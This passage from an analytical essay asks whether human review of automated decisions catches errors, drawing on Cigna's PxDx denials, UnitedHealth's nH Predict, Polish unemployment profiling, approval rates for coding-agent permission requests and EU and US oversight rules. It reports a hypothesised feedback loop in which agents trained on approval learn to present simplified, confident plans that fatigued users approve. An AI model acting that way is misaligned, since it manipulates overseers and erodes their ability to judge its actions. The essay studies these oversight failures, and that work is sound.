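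An outsider can find out how long a real check takes by timing a few competent people as they check a random sample with the full file. Even without such a test, reading speed sets a minimum. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer reads 32 words in 8 seconds, which is not enough for a two-page medical report. But the reviewer may have read the report the day before, or the log may cover only the final screen, so the outsider also needs to know when the logged time starts and stops.

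Average review times can be misleading. If a reviewer spends 5 seconds on each of nine items and a little over 9 minutes on the tenth, the average is 60 seconds, which seems reasonable. The outsider should therefore ask for the time spent on each item.

Even without time stamps, the hours paid for limit how many answers reviewers could have checked properly. If a proper check in the running example takes three minutes, checking all 1,000 answers takes 50 hours. If the organization paid for only 15 hours, reviewers had time to check at most 300. Unless they could tell which answers looked doubtful, they would have caught only about 30 percent of the errors, even if they made no mistakes.

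The override rate doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, but it does set an upper limit on that share. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers change 1 percent of its outputs, they have caught at most a tenth of its errors. If items go to reviewers at random, and one reviewer changes 8 percent while another changes none out of 500, the difference comes from the reviewers rather than the items. If the override rate is lower in late afternoon than in the morning, with the same model and items in random order, tired or hurried reviewers are a likely cause.

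Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend similar measures for people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Warning signs include review time that does not increase as the agent's work becomes more complex, and a reviewer who does not ask for more information when the stakes rise. The paper does not test how well these signs identify poor reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people can game it. For example, a reviewer who knows that approvals under 30 seconds attract attention can leave the window open longer.

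These signs may not be enough in a legal dispute about one decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that proving automation bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, since a caseworker who approved one wrongful refusal may simply have misread the file. They expect proof to come mainly from expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions in which reviewers worked and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

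### Cigna's PxDx denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." It checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment appropriate. If the diagnosis is not on the list, a company doctor signs off on the denial.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, drew on internal records and interviews with former employees. It reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims without reading them in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

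Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the reported workload also suggests that its medical directors spent only seconds on each claim. According to a company scorecard, one director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked eight hours a day for 40 days and did nothing else, she had 9.5 seconds per claim. Two other directors, with more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims, had at most about 14 and 18 seconds. This calculation assumes that the scorecard counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told the reporters. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

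Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the doctor is supposed to check. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna's lawyers describe a review of the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. A doctor might compare two codes with a list in a few seconds, but the software has already done that. The doctor can add something only by considering facts that the software did not, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records.

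Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had cited van Terheyden's records and still reached the wrong result, so opening the file does not guarantee a good decision. A single reversal also cannot show how many of the other denials were wrong.

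Speed was part of the system's purpose. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay smaller claims. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that manual review would require many more medical directors. If so, Cigna had too few doctors to review the claims individually, however conscientious they were.

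### What the court has decided about PxDx

Members of Cigna health plans sued in California in July 2023. The main statements about PxDx have very different standing:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Doctors denied claims in batches without opening patient files | Reported by ProPublica and alleged in the lawsuit; Cigna disputes it |
| They spent an average of 1.2 seconds per claim | Reported from internal documents; Cigna calls it inaccurate |
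| Claims from three of the six plaintiffs did not go through PxDx | Court finding, based on evidence that the plaintiffs did not rebut |
| Cigna broke its legal duties by using PxDx | Undecided |

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits but let three of them continue to argue that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan in its members' interests. Two could also continue under California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News reported that these claims survived because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

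At this stage, a court generally assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. The judge therefore did not find that Cigna's doctors rubber-stamped denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* calls the ruling a partial summary judgment, which would mean that the judge had weighed evidence on the main dispute. He weighed evidence only to decide whether three plaintiffs had the right to sue over PxDx.

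In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." Whether it is one matters little for judging the review, because a doctor can approve the result of a simple matching rule as automatically as that of a language model.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and trial was set for November 30, 2027. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* on October 30 that Cigna members had asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million people, apparently in this case. Another group is suing over PxDx in Connecticut.

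### Pressure to follow a prediction

Reviewers at Cigna reportedly lacked time and evidence. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, raises the question of whether staff were free to disagree with a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool. naviHealth reportedly set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days and could discipline staff who missed it.

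For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the tool. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others. Either way, a log of staff agreement with the tool would be poor evidence that the tool was right.

The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The "90% error rate" quoted on social media comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on the reversal rate. But the share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the patient supplies new information. Even if both figures are right, they show only that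 about 0.18 percent of denials were reversed, and the accuracy of the denials that were never appealed is unknown.

Appeals are more informative when more people make them. In 2023, the private Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled Americans denied 3.2 million requests to approve care. Patients appealed about 12 percent of these denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals, so appeals overturned roughly a tenth of all denials. These figures cover all such plans, whether or not they used AI.

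### Unemployed people in Poland and permission requests from AI agents

In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks in employment offices could change the profile the system assigned. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed the profile in only 0.58 percent of cases.

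If the system had assigned the wrong profile to even 5 percent of people, the clerks would have corrected at most 12 percent of its mistakes. The true error rate is unknown, and the clerks may have had little to correct, but only if a system that relied on a short interview was remarkably accurate. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. The tribunal ruled on where the rules about personal data had to be set out, not on whether the clerks exercised any judgment.

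A high approval rate is harder to interpret when most requests are harmless. AI agents that write software often ask the user for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of these requests. If 1 percent of requests were dangerous, the 7 percent that users refuse could include all the dangerous ones. But users who refused 7 percent at random would have the same approval rate and stop only about 7 percent of the dangerous requests.

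Mitchell and colleagues describe how frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue," in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each request also interrupts the user's own work. They suggest letting agents take some actions without asking, within set limits, and grouping related actions so that the user can judge them together. These changes would probably lower the approval rate even if users paid no more attention than before, because fewer of the remaining requests would be routine.

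Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not observed one. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, the agents may learn to present confident, simplified plans that tired users approve. This risk is a good reason to check some approvals independently before using them as training data.

### What the law requires

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
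|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since May 2018 | No significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | Effective oversight of high-risk systems by competent people |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Since January 2026; existing users have until January 2027 | Notices and other duties, unless a person is sufficiently involved |
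| Arizona's HB 2175 | Since July 2026 | A medical director's individual review before certain insurance denials |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a signature alone is not enough to avoid the rule, though the word "solely" might suggest it is. The guidelines require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture." The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

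The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a final decision counts as automated if it was decisively based on an automated one, even if a person could have decided otherwise. A bank whose employees can reject a score but almost never do could therefore still be making automated decisions. Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person affected consents, or when a law permits them and provides safeguards.

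Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

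Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, requiring at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to accept what the system shows them. Suppose two reviewers like the one in the running example must both approve a match. If they skip checks independently, 58 percent of wrong matches get through, and if they skip the same ones, 71 percent get through. If both judge every match for themselves and make their mistakes independently, 4 percent get through.

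California's privacy rules for automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company that meets all three conditions avoids the duties for automated decisions, so companies have a reason to overstate their reviewers' involvement. An outsider would need records of time, evidence and workload like those described above to dispute a company's account.

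Rules for health insurance tend to be more specific. The Cigna plaintiffs rely on a California statute that, as they describe it, lets only a competent licensed physician refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Submitting 50 denials at once would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But a director who opened every file for a minute and always agreed with the software might appear to comply, since the law sets no minimum for review time or for the share of errors caught.

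### Criticism of the rules

All four laws regulate who takes part in a decision or how, but none sets the share of errors that person must catch. Ben Green criticized this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use. He proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and present evidence that its form of human oversight works.

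Laux and Ruschemeier criticize Article 14 of the AI Act for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, when causes such as workload and training are largely under the control of the organization that uses the system. A provider might also try to comply by adding a notice about the bias, but a similar warning had only a modest effect when Vicente and Matute tested it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

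They also identify a loophole. A provider can classify some systems as not high-risk if they are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides this itself before selling the system. But the human reviewer may also defer to the system, and the duty to address automation bias does not apply once the system is classified as not high-risk.

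Testing is the obvious alternative to rules about awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, though they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require something so costly for every high-risk system. Seeded errors would reduce the cost, but reviewers can only be scored where there is a right answer. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that the provider treats as fair. The employer may still consider the result fair, since inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold. Regulators could more easily start by testing whether reviewers catch factual errors, such as a misread date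 or policy clause.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes a similar criticism of rules for US government agencies. States such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are introducing measures that include lists of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Spatola wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect a system's failures after repeated use. He reports that in his research, people who received direct answers relied on the system more over time and then became less able to detect even obvious errors.

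Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They think long use of AI weakens the skills and attention reviewers need, so a rule that relies on human review may gradually undermine its own safeguard. Some of their evidence is indirect, such as people's reports of their own difficulties and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from reviewing an insurance claim. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require studies that measure the same reviewers' catch rates over months or years.

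Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while its plan is still unfolding. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They agree that better tools, such as explanations and logs, are necessary, but not that these will solve the problem, because no tool can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the work.

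### Someone to appeal to

Another defense of these rules is that human review can serve purposes other than catching errors. People who lose a benefit or a loan may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can change the decision. Where the GDPR allows an automated decision because of a contract or consent, it gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights can be valuable even if the first reviewer catches few errors. For example, two Cigna doctors approved van Terheyden's refusal before an outside doctor overturned it.

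But an appeal helps only people who file one. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If people with wrongful denials were no more likely to appeal than others, 95 percent of wrongful denials would stand no matter how good the appeal reviewers were. Most would stand even if people with wrongful denials were five times as likely to appeal. Former Cigna employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal.

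Someone with the full file and no earlier approval to defend is a better choice to hear an appeal than the person who approved the original decision. The need for someone to appeal to is therefore a good argument for an independent appeal that is easy to use, but a weak one for requiring a signature on every decision from someone who has no time to read the file.
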